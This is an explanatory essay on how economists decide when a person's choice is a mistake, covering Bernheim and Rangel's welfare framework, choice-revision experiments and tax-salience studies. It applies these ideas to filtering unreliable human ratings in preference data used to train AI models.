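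The definition that covers Norma and the pedestrian does not cover a pure optimization failure, and such failures may well occur. In one experiment, people chose between two sums of money after working out how much each option would pay. Even when they understood that no risk was involved, they took the sum they had calculated to be smaller 5% of the time. Some of them may have distrusted their arithmetic, which would be a sensible reason to avoid an option they had to calculate.

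Bernheim and colleagues also stop using the word "mistake" for every choice that someone could improve on. Thinking takes effort, and a shortcut that saves enough effort may be the best policy for the person who uses it. They call a choice made this way improvable, because a planner with the same information and objectives but unlimited powers of calculation would choose differently. A rater paid a fixed sum per comparison might skim every answer without making a mistake in this sense, but the developer would still have good reason to doubt the ratings.

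### Why only some judgments can be wrong

Judgment failure is easy to define, but Bernheim and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prove. They consider the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they put too little weight on health. One could support it by showing that people care about their health but don't think about it when they buy a drink, that they underestimate the risk of disease, or that they don't realise what the disease would do to their lives. But all three are characterization failures. If someone takes all of this into account and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact would show that they are wrong.

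Bernheim had earlier made the same point by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. A direct judgment is about outcomes that the chooser wants for their own sake, and an indirect judgment is about the things that lead to those outcomes. If Norma wants fruit for its own sake, her ranking of apples and pears is a direct judgment and her choice between boxes is an indirect one. She judged the boxes badly because her choice didn't match her ranking of the fruit inside. Her ranking of the fruit can only be checked against someone else's opinion of what is good for her.

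Whether a choice is direct or indirect depends on what the chooser ultimately wants. If Norma wants a pleasant experience, then even choosing between an apple and a pear is indirect, and she could be wrong about which she would enjoy. Bernheim thinks this matters little for familiar fruit, because Norma knows what eating each is like. It would matter more for something she had never tried.

Flattery is a harder case. Suppose a writer asks a model to comment on their short story and then rates two responses. One says the dialogue is flat and explains how to fix it, and the other calls the story brilliant. The writer understands both and prefers the second.

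Whether this is a mistake depends on what the rater believes and wants. A rater who takes the praise to be accurate has misunderstood the response. A rater who knows the praise is exaggerated, but expects it to make them a better writer, has made an indirect judgment, and evidence about how writers improve could show it is false. But a rater who knows the praise is exaggerated, doesn't expect to learn from it, and enjoys it anyway has made a direct judgment, which is not a mistake on Bernheim's account.

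A developer could still decline to train on this choice, perhaps because the instructions asked for the more useful response or because the model will serve many other people who want honest comments. These are reasons to build a different product, and the developer should say so instead of claiming that the rater was confused.

Bernheim considers the objection that every choice we observe involves indirect judgments, and that human reasoning is so poor that all of these judgments are suspect. Respecting direct judgments would then be useless in practice, because nobody could observe one without distortion. He answers that behavioural economists have mostly found problems in limited areas, and that few of them think human decision-making is defective everywhere.

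A narrower objection remains, which is that an analyst who dislikes a choice can nearly always think of another consequence the chooser hasn't fully appreciated. The person with the sugary drink knows the risk of diabetes, but may not know what the twentieth year of diabetes is like. If the analyst raises the standard of understanding until the chooser agrees, the distinction between direct and indirect judgments doesn't protect the chooser. It works only if the analyst says in advance which facts the chooser needs to know.

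### Asking people whether they would revise a choice

Another approach is to let the chooser decide what counts as a mistake. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described how he had done this to himself. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage chose 1 and 4, as many people do. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes in a lottery with a hundred tickets:

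| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. Under the independence axiom of Savage's own theory, the part that two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them, so someone who takes Gamble 1 should also take Gamble 3. Savage reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

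Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, turned this into an experiment. They count breaking a rule as a mistake if the chooser would not keep breaking it after understanding the rule and what it implies for their choices. Their main study had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and tested six rules. These included independence, transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C), and a rule that people choose the same option whenever they face the same pair.

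The participants first said, for each rule, whether they wanted it to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves. They saw the rules as patterns of coloured circles, without knowing which lotteries the circles stood for. If a participant adopted transitivity and their payment came from that decision, the rule would choose A over C for them after they chose A over B and B over C. To test whether participants would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C.

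Next, the participants made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took these from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

About 85% of participants adopted each standard rule, and only about 10% adopted each reversed one. Adopting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time and those who had not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The table shows how people resolved the conflicts, along with results from a later online study of 500 people that dealt only with independence. (The few remaining cases are those in which people did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

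| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The first two rows are good evidence that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards, because people who only wanted to please the experimenters would have changed their choices just as readily to fit the reversed rules. In the online study, participants did change them just as readily. Nielsen and Rehbeck point to lower attention and understanding online, and they chose independence for that study because it is arguably the most complex of the six rules. But even in the laboratory, the responses to independence and its reverse were not significantly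 different. The experiment therefore gives rather weak support to independence, the rule that Savage's story was about.

People were much more likely to change their choices to fit rules that are easy to grasp. They did so in 79% of conflicts with the rule about choosing the same way twice and 66% of conflicts with transitivity, compared with 34% for independence. The online participants also took a test of reflective thinking. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. The lower-scoring group may have had a clearer preference for the rule or may have been deferring to it, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

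More than a third of conflicts in the laboratory stayed unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of them. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time a given rule came up for revision and 65% the last time. But some people may have liked both the rule in general and their choice in the particular case, and nothing in the experiment shows that either was a mistake.

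Bernheim objected to settling a conflict between two contexts by adding a third choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck have a partial answer, which is that people make the revised choice with strictly more information, because they can see both the rule and the choices that broke it. Their method also doesn't require a theory of what the chooser misunderstood. But it can only detect choices that conflict with a rule. If Norma always misremembered the yellow box in the same way, her choices would be consistent and the method would not detect the mistake.

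The developer could adapt this method to the hurried raters. Before the comparisons, each rater would say whether they want a rule that rejects any answer with a factual error. Afterwards, raters who had adopted the rule but chosen L would see the error and decide what to change. A rater who switched to S might still be deferring to the reference answer, but would at least have chosen the standard.

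### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues doubt that people have a consistent set of preferences beneath their errors, as talk of correcting choices may suggest. They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, when several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff because the price list is confusing has made a mistake, since we can rank the tariffs by cost without knowing anything about the customer's mind.

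Most of the cases that interest economists lack such a ranking. In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, while others received the mug and then named the price at which they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

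Economists who want to correct mistaken choices often try to work out what people would choose if their reasoning were perfect. According to Infante and colleagues, this treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The shell causes all the errors, and nobody explains why the agent inside has consistent preferences. Identifying the agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic responses would not obviously explain this. Slow thinking probably evolved later, to support the fast kind, and there is no obvious reason why it should be able to rank everything on its own.

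They support this with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Would SuperReasoner choose the same thing wherever the cake was?

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much better the fruit would be for his health and how much more he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he must also weigh health against enjoyment, and his reasoning may not determine how. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If he takes it, he hasn't overlooked a fact or made an invalid inference. So the display can affect his choice even though he reasons perfectly.

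Infante and colleagues find it unwarranted to require that a rational person have a complete ranking unaffected by the position of the food. They argue that even if this requirement were correct, it would not help us find Joe's preference. SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap in the ranking by making up a preference, arbitrarily if necessary. Nobody could discover which one he would make up, and it could hardly be a preference that Joe already had.

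### Preferences that people construct

Bernheim doesn't believe in stored preferences either, so the argument is less damaging to him than one might expect. He observes that at a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sensation of how well he is doing. He weighs these only when he has to make a choice or answer a question. Norma doesn't need a ranking in her head to usually pick apples over pears. She may be weighing them in a similar way each time, or following a rule of thumb that she adopted to save effort.

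On this view, even a direct judgment can depend on context, because context can affect how much weight people give to different parts of their experience. Joe may really weigh enjoyment more heavily when the cake is in front of him. He understands both options in both displays, so neither choice is a mistake under Bernheim's definition.

If choices don't reveal a true preference, it is unclear why anyone should defer to them. Bernheim and Rangel answer that choices may deserve respect because they are choices, even if they reflect nothing deeper. Bernheim later argued more fully that when people choose for themselves, they weigh up their experience to select what is best for them, and that someone who chooses on their behalf has the same purpose. Other judgments may serve different purposes. For example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, then takes a soda because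 she has to drive home. She meant "happier" in a narrow sense, and she took more into account when she chose than when she answered.

Not everyone accepts that this is enough. Sugden later argued in *The Community of Advantage* that economists should judge policies by the opportunities they give people. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies to his criticisms and sets out limits of his alternative. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's critique once economists rethink why they measure welfare by choice.

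The framework does have an advantage over methods that try to reconstruct a single ranking, because it lets the retained choices disagree and ranks one option over another only where they don't. Infante and colleagues call the basic version of this criterion "rather unhelpful", since it may leave many options unranked. But for someone who doubts that a complete ranking exists, leaving those options unranked is the right result.

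### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Some AI researchers think AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that people can hold values that share no common scale. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to each system's social role and negotiated by the people affected. For instance, a standard for writing assistants might rule out flattery, whether or not preferring it was a mistake.

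With a negotiated standard, the developer would not have to infer everything from ratings. But the people negotiating it also make choices, and they can misread a proposal or vote in a hurry, so it would still be necessary to tell informed choices from confused ones.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues raise the more practical concern that corrections for bias could become a way to remove inconvenient feedback. Economists have argued about a similar danger for years. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides them into those who think findings about human error support mandates and bans, those who would use the findings only to support "nudges" that leave people free to choose, and those who oppose paternalism. The word "mistake" matters in this argument because policies that overrule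 adults sound much milder if the adults were only making mistakes. Infante and colleagues point out that a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is overruling the child for the child's own good. The child wants the chocolate and isn't mistaken about how it tastes.

The definition of characterization failure gives some protection against this, because it would let a developer discard a rating if the rater missed a false date, but not if the rater simply likes long answers. The developer should also test all raters the same way. If only the raters who chose L had to show that they had read both answers, the developer would discard careless choices of L but keep careless choices of S. Bernheim and colleagues add that wrongly flagging a sound choice is worse than missing a bad one, because an analyst can always add another test to catch the bad one later.

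Most of the clear cases still count as mistakes even if there is no true preference. Norma took the wrong box if she would have taken the other one after looking, and the pedestrian made a mistake because he would have waited if he had seen the bus. Neither judgment depends on a ranking of everything they might ever want. But without a true preference, we may no longer be able to expect the remaining choices to agree once the mistakes are removed. People in the mug experiment could have chosen as they did without misunderstanding anything, and there may be no fact about what the mug was really worth to them.

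The same could be true of S and L. If the hurried raters overlooked the error in L, and would have chosen S had they seen it, their choices were mistakes. But they may have seen the error and still preferred the fuller answer, perhaps because they weigh accuracy and detail differently when time is short. In that case both sets of choices reflect real preferences, and there is no single value of r(S) − r(L) for the developer to find.

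## Evidence that a choice context is unreliable

The simplest way to learn whether the hurried raters overlooked the error in L is to ask them. If the error is a wrong date, for example, the developer could ask each rater right after the vote which date the longer answer gave. A rater who doesn't know can't have taken the date into account, whatever they think of wrong dates.

Bernheim recommends factual questions of this kind as evidence of characterization failure, his term for misunderstanding the options, and notes that one can pay people for correct answers. In one of his examples, Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay at most $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passed. She may be underconfident, but comparing $60 with her chance of passing would not show it, because nobody knows that chance and because money may be worth more to her if she passes and wants to celebrate,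 or if she fails and wants consolation.

An economist could instead ask her what share of her science tests she has passed over the last three years. Suppose she says 70%, learns that the true figure is 90%, and raises her price from $60 to $80. If further questions reveal no other fact that she has got wrong, the economist should use the $80 price. If she had stuck to $60 after learning the true figure, her poor memory would have made no difference, and the economist could keep using the original price.

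Tests of general knowledge are less direct, but one test can cover many choices. Suppose Norman bets on a fair coin and pays less for a bet on heads after a run of heads. A few questions about probability may show that he thinks a run of heads makes tails more likely. Bernheim suggests renaming the two sides of the coin before every flip, without telling Norman which new name goes with which side. The bets are just as good as before, but Norman can no longer see a run, so what he pays probably won't depend on earlier flips. The economist can then use the prices from the renamed coin.

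Records of attention don't depend on what people remember or admit. People tend to pick options near the top of a list, and Bernheim suggests that eye-tracking could show whether they look less at options further down. If a paid quiz also showed that they remember those options poorly, we could reasonably conclude that they were choosing from a shorter list. But people can look at something without understanding it, and they can have good reasons to stop looking. A rater who finds a false date in the first line of L may not need to read the rest.

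People's later comments can link a particular misunderstanding to a particular choice, but people are more likely to speak up when they are disappointed. If Norma had opened the yellow box and liked the pears, she might never have mentioned that she expected bananas. A developer who waits for complaints will therefore hear more about misunderstandings that ended badly than about those that ended well. Asking every rater the same question reduces this problem.

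### Evidence from the brain

Bernheim and Rangel also see a role for neuroscience. They imagine a person who picks x after hearing both options described aloud, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. We would trust the choice of x if the room was dark, if an eye doctor certified that the person was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process vision. Each fact suggests that the person never took in the written part.

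Bernheim and Rangel's main application is addiction. One system in the brain learns which cues tend to come before rewards, and addictive substances make it exaggerate the connection. Someone who walks past a familiar bar may therefore expect a drink to be more rewarding than it will be. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices made near such cues rest on badly processed information. They would rely instead on choices made under other conditions, such as committing in advance to stay away.

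This evidence applies to a whole type of context, so it doesn't show that any particular drink was a mistake. It also doesn't apply to every case where people plan to be patient and then give in. Bernheim accepts the medical consensus that addiction is a problem but considers it a distinctive condition of the brain. Someone who plans to save and then spends the money may have no such malfunction.

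### Provisional flags

Often nobody has collected any of this evidence, and the developer may know only that the hurried raters had ten seconds to read two answers. Bernheim and Rangel propose calling a choice situation provisionally suspect when reasonable people would agree that it makes full and accurate thinking unlikely. The analyst excludes choices made in suspect situations, and anyone who objects can repeat the analysis with them included.

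In the S and L data, this check gives an estimate of r(S) − r(L) of −0.20 with all two hundred comparisons and 0.85 without the hurried ones. Because the flag changes the sign of the estimate, the developer can't rely on a general impression that ten seconds is too short.

If 60 rather than 20 of the hundred hurried raters had chosen S, the estimate would have been 0.62 with the hurried choices and 0.85 without them. S would have won either way, so there would have been less reason to argue about the time limit. The check can show that a disputed flag has little effect on a conclusion, but not that the flag is correct.

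When it matters whether a choice context is flagged as unreliable, Bernheim and Rangel want to settle the dispute with evidence about how people processed the information, such as whether anyone could read both answers in ten seconds.

### Ten dollars at 6% a day

Bernheim's compound interest example shows what a knowledge test can add. Norman can buy one of two assets. Asset A is a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. Asset B pays $24 in 15 days. Asset A grows to 10 × 1.06¹⁵, or about $23.97, so the two are worth the same apart from rounding. Suppose Norman would pay at most $12 for A and $17 for B.

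If B shows what the money is really worth to him, he could lose up to $5 by relying on his valuation of A. At a price of $14, for example, he would turn down A and lose $3, because A is worth $17 to him.

The gap is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Norman has misunderstood anything. The two descriptions may have made him think about different things, such as what he could buy with $24 or what he would have to give up while waiting. If so, he could understand both assets and still value them differently. The gap also doesn't show which valuation to distrust. A is harder to work out, which makes a misunderstanding of A more likely but not certain.

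Suppose Norman then fails a test on compound interest. He needs to understand compound interest to value A, but not to value B, so the economist now has a reason to set aside the $12 and keep the $17. If he had passed, the gap would remain unexplained.

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi tried this approach on people recruited through an online labour market. The participants valued ten future payments, each described once as a plain sum and once as an investment, without being told that the descriptions matched. One payment, for example, was about $20 in 36 days, which the investment version described as the proceeds of $10 invested at 2% a day for 36 days.

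Before this, some participants watched a video about compound interest, while a control group watched one on another financial topic. Participants in the first experiment only watched the video, while those in the second also solved practice problems and received automated feedback on their answers. The table gives the results, with valuations in cents per dollar of future payment. The gap is the average absolute difference between a person's two valuations of the same payment.

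| Group | Score on compound-interest test | Value when described as an investment | Gap between the two valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, control | 39% | 59 | 24 |
| First experiment, video | 68% | 73 | 23 |
| Second experiment, control | 37% | 60 | 26 |
| Second experiment, video and practice | 69% | 75 | 19 |

Both lessons raised test scores by about 30 percentage points and made people value the investments more. The higher valuations look like progress because people tend to underestimate compound interest, but only the lesson with practice clearly narrowed the gap. The small change in the gap in the first experiment could easily be due to chance.

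In the control groups, about 60% of valuations were lower for the investment than for the equivalent plain sum, and the rest were equal or higher. The video without practice raised valuations of the investment regardless of whether they had been too low, so it helped people who had undervalued it but hurt those who had already valued it correctly or too highly. The lesson with practice mainly raised the valuations that had been too low.

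Ambuehl and colleagues also made two versions of the first video. One left out a rule of thumb for calculating compound interest, and the other left out the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest. The version with the rule raised test scores to 65% but had no clear effect on valuations. The version with the rhetoric raised scores only to 49%, but it raised the average valuation of the investments to 78 cents.

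Knowing how to calculate compound interest and using that knowledge were therefore largely separate. This makes failing a knowledge test stronger evidence that a choice is unreliable than passing is evidence that it is reliable. If an analyst had kept only the choices of people who passed, many more choices would have qualified after the first video, but the average valuation would not have been noticeably more accurate.

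The gap is an imperfect measure too. The rhetoric alone reduced it from 24 cents to 20, although people learned little about the calculation from it. Most people started out undervaluing the investments, so raising their valuations may have brought many of them closer to the plain valuation by luck.

The method also assumes that people understand the plain description. Even with that description, participants valued a dollar in 72 days at only about 70 cents. Ambuehl and colleagues suspect that some were very impatient or doubted that they would receive the money. They prove that, for small amounts and under certain assumptions about preferences, distortions like these rescale the gap between the two valuations without changing which lesson does better. For example, if someone thinks there is only an 80% chance of payment, both valuations fall by about a fifth, and so does the gap.

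The lesson with practice also raised the plain valuations by about 8 cents, which better arithmetic alone would not explain. The gap still narrowed after Ambuehl and colleagues adjusted for this increase.

### Taxes that shoppers know about

American shops often post prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft studied whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks, they posted tax-inclusive prices for 750 products in a grocery store. Demand for these products fell by about 8% relative to other products and nearby stores, although they cost no more than before.

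In their analysis of the costs of taxation, Chetty, Looney and Kroft treat purchases at tax-inclusive prices as the better guide to what shoppers want. Bernheim finds this plausible but objects that they assert, without proving it, a characterization failure, meaning that shoppers misunderstand their options when posted prices leave out the tax. Their own survey found that people leaving the store knew about the taxes, so the failure can't be explained by shoppers not knowing that the tax applied.

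Shoppers might still forget the tax while choosing what to buy. But Bernheim offers another explanation, that a posted tax makes people think about giving money to the government and so consider more carefully what else they could do with it. In that case, they might buy less when the tax is posted even though they understood the price in both contexts.

Chetty and colleagues say in the original paper that their method works without a theory of why people fail to respond optimally to taxes. This is an advantage if shoppers may be forgetting the tax, misjudging its size or doing bad arithmetic, because the economist doesn't have to decide which. But it doesn't answer Bernheim, who questions whether the shoppers failed at all.

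Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, had 2,998 people shop online for household products with no sales tax, their usual local tax, or three times that tax. On average, the shoppers reacted to the usual tax as if it were 25% of its real size.

Suppose someone would pay at most $5.40 for a bottle of detergent with no tax. If the shop adds 40 cents in tax at the till, they should accept a posted price of at most $5. If they react to only a quarter of the tax, they will accept a posted price of up to $5.30 and could pay $5.70, which is 30 cents over their limit.

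The benchmark here is a purchase with no tax, so a dislike of seeing the tax on the price tag can't explain why people underreact to it. Shoppers facing the triple tax reacted as if it were just under half its actual size. This also fits inattention, since shoppers lose more money by ignoring a large tax than a small one.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones still have to assume that shoppers choose well when there is no tax and care only about what they end up with. They say they treat choices under a tax as provisionally suspect, in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. Stopping shoppers as they reach for a product and asking what they expect to pay for it at the till would give more direct evidence. A survey at the exit shows what shoppers know, but not what they were thinking about when they chose.

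### What preference data leave out

A developer who trains a model on people's comparisons usually has less information than these economists had. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses and the rater's vote. Many include timestamps, and some identify the rater. The datasets usually leave out how long the rater had been working, what they had read beforehand, and whether they had taken a break.

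Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters reward. For example, a strained rater might start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. If a fraction f of the votes come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, that response's share of the votes rises by f × δ.

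With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a comforting response that would otherwise have won half the votes wins 53%. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this adds about 0.12 to its reward relative to the alternative. If the developer trains a policy on this reward with penalty strength τ = 0.1, the odds of the comforting response rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody yet knows how large the real effect is.

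Collecting more votes would not remove the shift, just as it would not for the pooled votes on S and L. Having many raters may also help less than it seems. Suppose a thousand raters work in groups of 200 that share a schedule and a workload, and the correlation between votes within a group is 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, each group provides as much information as 200/(1 + 199 × 0.1) independent raters, which is fewer than ten, and all thousand provide as much as about 48. Raters who share a bias will also tend to agree, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that their votes are reliable.

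Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for indirect signs of unreliability. Timestamps can show how long a session lasted, and the prompts can show how much distressing material a rater has recently seen. If votes drift as a session goes on, or change suddenly when the instructions change, the developer has a reason to investigate. The drift could also come from a change in the tasks, and shuffling the order of the prompts would help to show whether it does.

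They also propose an audit that needs no access to raters. It checks whether a model's responses to people in distress show the predicted pattern of early comfort and late advice, and whether its answers to neutral questions lack it. They plan to try the audit on three training stages of an open model, with 200 prompts, but their paper reports no results. As they acknowledge, the audit could show that the pattern exists but not that the raters' state caused it. Most of the public evidence about strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, and much less concerns people who compare responses.

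Even with clear evidence of a shift, the developer would still face Norman's problem. A rater who has read about grief all afternoon may understand both responses perfectly and give more weight to kindness. The rater may even have become a better judge of what grieving people need. To flag these votes as mistakes, the developer would need some sign that the raters had stopped reading properly or had misunderstood the responses.

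Attention checks can provide evidence that a choice context is unreliable. The developer includes a few comparisons in which one response is plainly bad, perhaps because it answers a different question. A rater who picks the bad response probably wasn't reading at that moment, though this is weaker evidence about a vote the rater cast an hour earlier. Passing proves little if the bad response is too obvious, because someone who skims can notice that an answer about volcanoes doesn't belong under a question about taxes and still miss a wrong date in another response.

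### Flags as tests with errors

No test will flag exactly the unreliable choices. Suppose 200 of 1,000 choices are unreliable, and a test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will miss 40 unreliable choices and flag 80 reliable ones.

| | Unreliable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

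A third of the flagged comparisons are sound. Removing all the flagged comparisons leaves 760, of which 40 (about 5%) are unreliable, compared with 20% at the start. This reduction may well be worth losing 80 sound comparisons.

A much larger share of the same test's flags are wrong when unreliable choices are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 comparisons were unreliable, the test would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. A developer who tries out a test on careless raters should expect a larger share of wrong flags when using it on careful ones.

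Using two tests can help, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent. Flagging only the comparisons that fail both tests would catch 128 of the 200 unreliable ones and wrongly flag 8 sound ones. Flagging those that fail either test would catch 192 but wrongly flag 152 sound ones. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a quiz and an attention check may both miss a rater who reads quickly but remembers well.

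To measure the test's error rates, the developer needs some comparisons already known to be reliable or unreliable. One option is to give some raters plenty of time and a paid quiz when they read two answers, have others skim the same answers for a few seconds, and see which comparisons the test flags. Raters told to skim may not behave like bored raters, so the measured rates are only approximate. The developer also has to check some comparisons the test did not flag, to estimate how many unreliable ones it missed.

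### Flags that depend on the option chosen

Random errors in flagging mostly reduce the amount of data, but errors that depend on which option the rater chose can produce a preference that the raters don't have. Suppose a hundred raters read S and L carefully and split 50 to 50. The developer thinks nobody sensible would choose L and finds some reason to discard 80% of the votes for it. That leaves 50 votes for S and 10 for L, so S appears to win 83% of the vote. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the estimated reward difference goes from 0 to ln 5, or about 1.61. If the developer had discarded 80% of all the votes at random, about ten would remain on each side, and the estimate would be noisier but not biased.

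A good flag can remove a larger share of the votes for one option than for the other. Imagine another hundred raters, of whom 50 read carefully and 50 skim. The careful readers choose S 40 times and L 10 times, while the skimmers choose S 10 times and L 40 times, so the total is again 50 to 50. A perfect test for skimming would remove 40 of the 50 votes for L and only 10 of the 50 votes for S. S would then have 80% of the remaining votes, the same share it got from the careful readers.

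In both cases, the flag removes 80% of the votes for L, and S ends up with about 80% of the final count. But only the second flag depends on how people read, so a skimmer who chose S is as likely to lose their vote as a skimmer who chose L. To find out which kind of flag they have, the developer has to compare raters who read equally well but voted differently, and see whether the test flags them equally often.

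A flag can depend on the choice even when nobody intends it to. A quiz that asks only about the wrong date in L will be easier for raters who rejected L because of that date than for raters who read just as carefully but cared more about the detail. Asking about both answers would be fairer. Timing also matters because raters who are asked about dates before they vote may start looking for errors, while those asked afterward may defend their choice.

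Using agreement with experts as evidence carries the same risk. If an expert prefers S and the developer flags every rater who disagrees, no votes for L remain and S wins with 100%, so the result reflects only the expert's preference. The developer could instead compare raters with experts on separate factual questions with known answers, and use the scores to decide whose votes on S and L to flag. A rater with a low score would then lose their vote whichever answer they had picked.

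## Deleting flagged choices and using the rest

An analyst who has flagged some choices as probably unreliable can delete them and learn from the rest. Bernheim divides this into two steps: deciding which choices to keep and building a ranking from them. Quizzes, attention checks and other nonchoice evidence matter only in the first step, because the second uses only the choices that were kept.

The retained choices may still conflict. An analyst who needs them all to fit one consistent ranking will be tempted to keep deleting choices until no conflicts remain, even without evidence that those choices are unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel remove this temptation by defining a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked.

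### Ranking options when choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation places x above y if, across all the retained choices, the chooser never takes y when x is available. They assume that the retained choices include at least one from every finite set of options. Without an assumption like this, two options that never appeared together would each rank above the other, because the chooser would never have taken either one when the other was available.

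Suppose an employee chooses among three pension funds, A, B and C, in two contexts. In one, the form lists each fund's fee beside its name, and in the other it lists the fees in a footnote.

| Funds on offer | Fee beside the name | Fee in a footnote |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | B |

The employee never chooses C when another fund is available, so A and B both rank above C. A and B are unranked relative to each other because the employee sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A. The analyst can tell that moving the employee from C to either of the other funds would be an improvement, but not whether moving them from B to A would be.

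Now suppose a quiz shows that the employee did not know B's fee when it was in the footnote. The analyst deletes the choices made in that context, and the remaining choices rank A above B and B above C.

Deleting choices can add comparisons to the ranking but can't remove any, provided the retained choices still include one from every set. This is because x ranks above y unless the retained choices include one of y when x was available, and a deletion can remove such choices but can't create them. A ranking with more comparisons isn't necessarily more accurate, though. If the analyst had deleted the other context, the ranking would have been equally complete, with B at the top.

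Sometimes a gap in the ranking amounts to a range of values. In an example from Bernheim, Norman has two tickets to a football game, and the lowest price he would accept for them varies between $50 and $60 depending on the context, so that is the range of what using them is worth to him. He should turn down an offer of $40 and accept one of $70, but his choices don't determine whether he should sell at $55. Evidence that some of the contexts are unreliable could narrow the range.

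### Why the ranking has no cycles

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the unambiguous choice relation never has a cycle, however inconsistent the choices are. A ranking with a cycle would be useless for advice, because following it could take someone from A to B to C and back to A, with every step counted as an improvement.

Suppose that A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, and consider a retained choice from all three. Each option has another available option ranked above it, so the chooser can't take any of them. But they must take one, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

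The proof requires a retained choice from all three options. If an analyst has only choices between pairs, and the chooser takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, the relation has a cycle. A single choice from the full set breaks the cycle. For example, if the chooser takes A from the three, they have taken A when C was available, so C no longer ranks above A. The remaining ranking is slightly odd because A is above B and B is above C, but A and C are unranked.

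Bernheim and Rangel also show that the unambiguous choice relation is the most informative ranking that never overrules a retained choice, meaning that it never places an available option above the one the chooser took. An empty ranking also overrules nothing, but it gives no guidance. Suppose another ranking overrules no retained choice and places x above y. Then no retained choice has y chosen when x was available, because the ranking would overrule it. This is the condition for x to be above y in the unambiguous choice relation, so that relation includes every comparison in the other ranking.

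Bernheim defends the requirement that the analyst never overrule a retained choice. He argues that the first step was supposed to remove every choice that the evidence shows to be a mistake. If an analyst calls a retained choice a mistake in the second step, either they have evidence they should have used in the first step or they have no evidence. He proves that the unambiguous choice relation is the only one that meets this requirement, has no cycles, and ranks x above y whenever the chooser never chooses y when x is available.

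### Other ways to settle a conflict

Several other rules are meant to fill the gaps without evidence about how people made their choices. Bernheim and Rangel consider four of them and find problems with each.

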